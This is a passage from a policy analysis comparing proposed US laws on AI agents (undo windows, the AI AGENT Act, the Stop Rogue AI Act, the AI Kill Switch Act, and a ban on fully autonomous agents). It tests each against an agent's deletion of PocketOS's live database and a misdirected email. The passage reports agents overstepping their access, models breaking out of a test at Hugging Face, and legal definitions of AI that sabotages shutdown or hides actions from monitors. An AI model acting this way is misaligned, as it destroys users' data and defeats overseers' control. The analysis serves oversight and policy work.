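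An undo window only helps if the agent can't close it. If an agent can use the same credential to delete a database and erase the saved copy, it may do both when trying to free up space. A statute could require a separate credential, held by a person, for any action that shortens the window. It could also require the service to warn someone through a channel the agent doesn't control, because an agent with access to the firm's mailbox might archive the warning.

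Keeping copies of deleted data for two days would take only about 2% more storage if customers delete 1% of their stored data each day. The delay is more awkward for customers who want their data gone immediately, such as a company that has just published a password by mistake. The service could hide the data at once and erase it two days later, which would normally meet the GDPR's one-month deadline for answering an erasure request.

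Payments are harder because a delay that protects the payer also keeps the recipient waiting. A two-day hold on every payment would delay wages and urgent purchases, so a law would probably have to be limited to large payments to new payees. Banks and hosting companies would bear the cost and might oppose the rule, but it would protect their customers from mistakes by people and ordinary scripts as well as agents.

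The rule would not help when no service holds the data. The developer who lost 48,218 files in September kept them on a personal computer, so no outside company could have delayed the deletion. A legislature could extend the duty to companies that make operating systems, but that would affect almost every computer in the world.

### Limits on delegated authority

U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. It is before the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill mainly aims to promote competition, and would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to let people use agents of their choice. For example, an Amazon customer could use an independent shopping agent instead of Amazon's own assistant, Alexa.

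The draft also sets conditions on the agent's authority. The user must expressly authorise the agent in a way that is "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". The agent must follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It must keep real-time records of its actions and may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. Users can't waive these duties by accepting terms of service.

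The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would register the companies that provide these agents and could revoke their registration. It would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, so a fault that affected 10,000 people could become very expensive. But the draft puts the duties on the agent, which can't pay a fine because it is software. The provider has to take "reasonable measures" to make the agent comply and is liable for a "pattern or practice" of violations, so a company whose agent made one disastrous purchase might escape a penalty.

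The draft does not require agents to ask before taking an irreversible action, or platforms to offer an undo window. A user can prevent further purchases by revoking the agent's authority, but this does not reverse a purchase already made. Under the draft, the FTC could set special terms for agents in particular commercial settings, including the scope of their access, because of the risks to privacy, financial security and personal safety. It might use that power to require confirmation of large payments, but the draft does not oblige it to do so.

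Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The draft bill doesn't settle whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider should bear the loss. It leaves part of this problem to a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to protect businesses and the government from agents that act through fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake".

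Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, is sympathetic to the bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet fulfil its duties. Even a well-meaning provider may be unable to control an agent completely, and checking that an agent has stayed loyal to its user is technically very hard. Small agent makers would benefit from guaranteed access to the platforms. The platforms have the most obvious reason to oppose the bill, because they would lose some control over how people shop and possibly some advertising income.

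Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the House on 9 September, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The bill deals with how organisations keep track of the agents on their own networks. NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write standards for keeping an up-to-date inventory of agents, verifying who built and runs each one, monitoring them in real time, and revoking their access.

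According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, the standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies would have to apply them, and companies that want federal contracts would come under pressure to do the same. The bill does not list actions that need approval, although the standards would cover how to block an agent's actions.

The bill's supporters include two advocacy groups and three companies: Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox. The companies would benefit from the bill, though they may also be right about the risk. Infoblox praises the bill for promoting standards based on the domain name system, the internet's address book. Infoblox and GoDaddy sell services connected with that system. Axios notes that AI bills have made little progress in this Congress.

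### Powers to stop a system

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It would apply to a company that offers others a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. This could include a company that builds a popular product on another developer's model.

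These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts, or shut the whole system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security. An incident is covered if an AI system sabotages an instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. It is also covered if the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

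After such an incident, the department could order the company to take proportionate action. The bill directs the department to consider milder steps than a full shutdown, such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the order would stand, and the company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day.

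A shutdown can stop an agent that is still causing harm but cannot undo what it has already done. The process is also slow compared with how fast an agent can act, since the department has to establish that an incident has occurred and consult the Commerce Department and the intelligence services. Shutting down a widely used model could itself cause irreversible harm if a hospital or power company depended on it, which is why the bill mentions backup systems. A developer that has published its model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) can shut down its own service but not the copies that other people run.

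The bill might not cover the incident its sponsors cited. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) also points out that one of those models was not yet available to customers. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models escaped. OpenAI could reply that the models were still in "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define.

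Several AI safety groups support the bill, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive. Other governments also worry about Washington's power over the models they use, which gives the administration a diplomatic reason for caution. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch".

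Opponents can also argue that the government already has such a power, since the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. Lieu takes the shutdown as evidence for the bill, because officials had to improvise with a trade law that offered no intermediate steps and no defined level of risk. That is a good argument for clearer procedures, but the shutdown also weakens the claim that the government could do nothing without the bill.

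The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, when it would otherwise lapse. If it does lapse, a new version would have an influential sponsor, because Lieu will then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that Democrats control. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in mandatory kill switches from both parties, but describes the timing of any AI law as uncertain under divided government.

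### A ban on fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argue against building the most autonomous agents. They rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lower levels, the model chooses among steps or tools a programmer has provided. At the highest level, it can write and run new code beyond any limits people set in advance.

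Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people rises with each level of autonomy. Language models make mistakes at every level, but a more autonomous system can act on a mistake before anyone sees it, and one error can lead to others. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when US warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by checking other warning systems. They believe that less autonomous agents can provide many of the same benefits while leaving people able to intervene.

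This argument is strongest for agents that write their own code. Lists and budgets work poorly for them because a legislature can name actions, and a developer can score tools, only if they know in advance what the agent will be able to do. An agent that writes its own code can create a way of deleting data or sending messages that nobody has listed or scored.

However, many coding agents, including some of the most widely used, already write and run their own code. A ban that followed this definition literally would remove products that many companies rely on. A ban that covered only agents no person could stop would not apply to almost anything on the market, including the agent at PocketOS. Whether an agent meets the definition also depends on its settings. A user can make Claude Code more autonomous without changing the model, so a ban on development would restrict the developer because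 of a choice the user makes.

Mitchell and colleagues present a position for developers and policymakers rather than a draft law, so they don't specify a regulator or a penalty. The closest bills in Congress would limit how capable AI can be, rather than how autonomously it can act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced versions of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The House version would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules, and would ban AI that surpasses people in most fields. An office agent built on a model already on sale could still delete files during the pause.

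### The PocketOS deletion under each proposal

The table shows what each proposal would probably have done about the nine-second deletion of PocketOS's live database and about an email sent to the wrong person.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | PocketOS deletion | Email to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for named actions | SB 833, the nearest attempt, has lapsed | Prevented, if the hosting company had to ask | Prevented, if the reviewer notices |
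| Irreversibility budget | Research proposal | Probably not prevented | Limits the number of emails |
| Compulsory undo window | Some services offer one voluntarily | Loss limited | Helps only before delivery |
| AI AGENT Act | In a Senate committee | Did not apply | May apply, but only afterwards |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced in the House | Voluntary, but might have exposed the token | Little effect |
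| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | No practical effect | No practical effect |
| Ban on fully autonomous agents | Academic argument | Prevented, if it covered coding agents | Usually would not apply |

Mandatory approval would have worked best if it had applied to Railway, the hosting company, much as PocketOS's founder proposed. Few people would approve a request to delete their live database in the middle of a routine task. If the duty had applied only to PocketOS, the agent's software would have had to detect that a network request with a borrowed token was a deletion, and it might have failed to do so.

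The budget has the same problem, because the software can't score an action correctly without recognising it. Even with a score of 1.0, the deletion alone would not have used up a budget of 2.0, so the budget would have stopped the agent only if much of it had already been used and the software counted the deletion in advance.

An undo window would have kept the data and let PocketOS itself cancel the deletion. The car rental firms would still have lost access to their bookings, though probably for much less than the reported 30 hours.

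The AI AGENT Act would not have applied, because it covers agents that people use on very large consumer platforms, and PocketOS was using a hosting service for software developers. Its principle was still right for this case, because a more limited token would probably have prevented the deletion. The standards under the Stop Rogue AI Act might have led PocketOS to discover how much access the token gave, but the company would have been free to ignore them.

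The AI Kill Switch Act sets its damage threshold at $100 million, far more than PocketOS lost. A lawyer might argue that the Act still applied because the agent pursued a goal nobody intended, a ground that requires no minimum loss. But no government order could have arrived in the nine seconds the deletion took, and shutting down Claude Opus 4.6 for every customer afterwards would have been out of proportion to one deletion.

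### An email to the wrong person

Suppose an agent at a small firm emails the staff salary list to a client instead of the accountant. An undo window helps only if someone notices the wrong address before the email is delivered, and nobody is watching when the agent works unattended. Holding emails for several hours would give people a better chance of catching the mistake, but it would make email much less useful.

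Mandatory approval could prevent the mistake if the list covered emails with personal data. The software would then have to detect what is in each attachment, and the reviewer would have to notice the error. If the firm had both a client and an accountant called Anna, a reviewer could easily approve a request that showed only "send report.xlsx to Anna". It would help if the request also showed the full address, whether the recipient works outside the firm, and that the file lists salaries.

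A budget would not stop a single email unless its score was very high, but it could limit the damage if the agent started sending the list to the firm's whole contact book. If each message scored 0.1 and the budget was 2.0, the agent would have to stop after 20 recipients instead of reaching 500. The limit works only if the software counts recipients, because a single message to 500 people is one tool call.

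The AI AGENT Act could apply if an individual's agent used a mail service with more than 50 million US customers. Sending a private file to a stranger would probably violate the user's reasonable expectations, and the agent's records would show what it had sent and to whom. The FTC could penalise the provider for repeated failures, which might make later agents more careful. The employees in this example would benefit little, because the agent owes its duties to its user, not to them.

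Mitchell and colleagues' proposed ban would usually not apply to an assistant that can only search a mailbox and send messages. The ban covers only their highest level of autonomy, and this assistant falls below it because it uses tools that a programmer gave it. Yet an email it sends is harder to undo than most of what a coding agent does.
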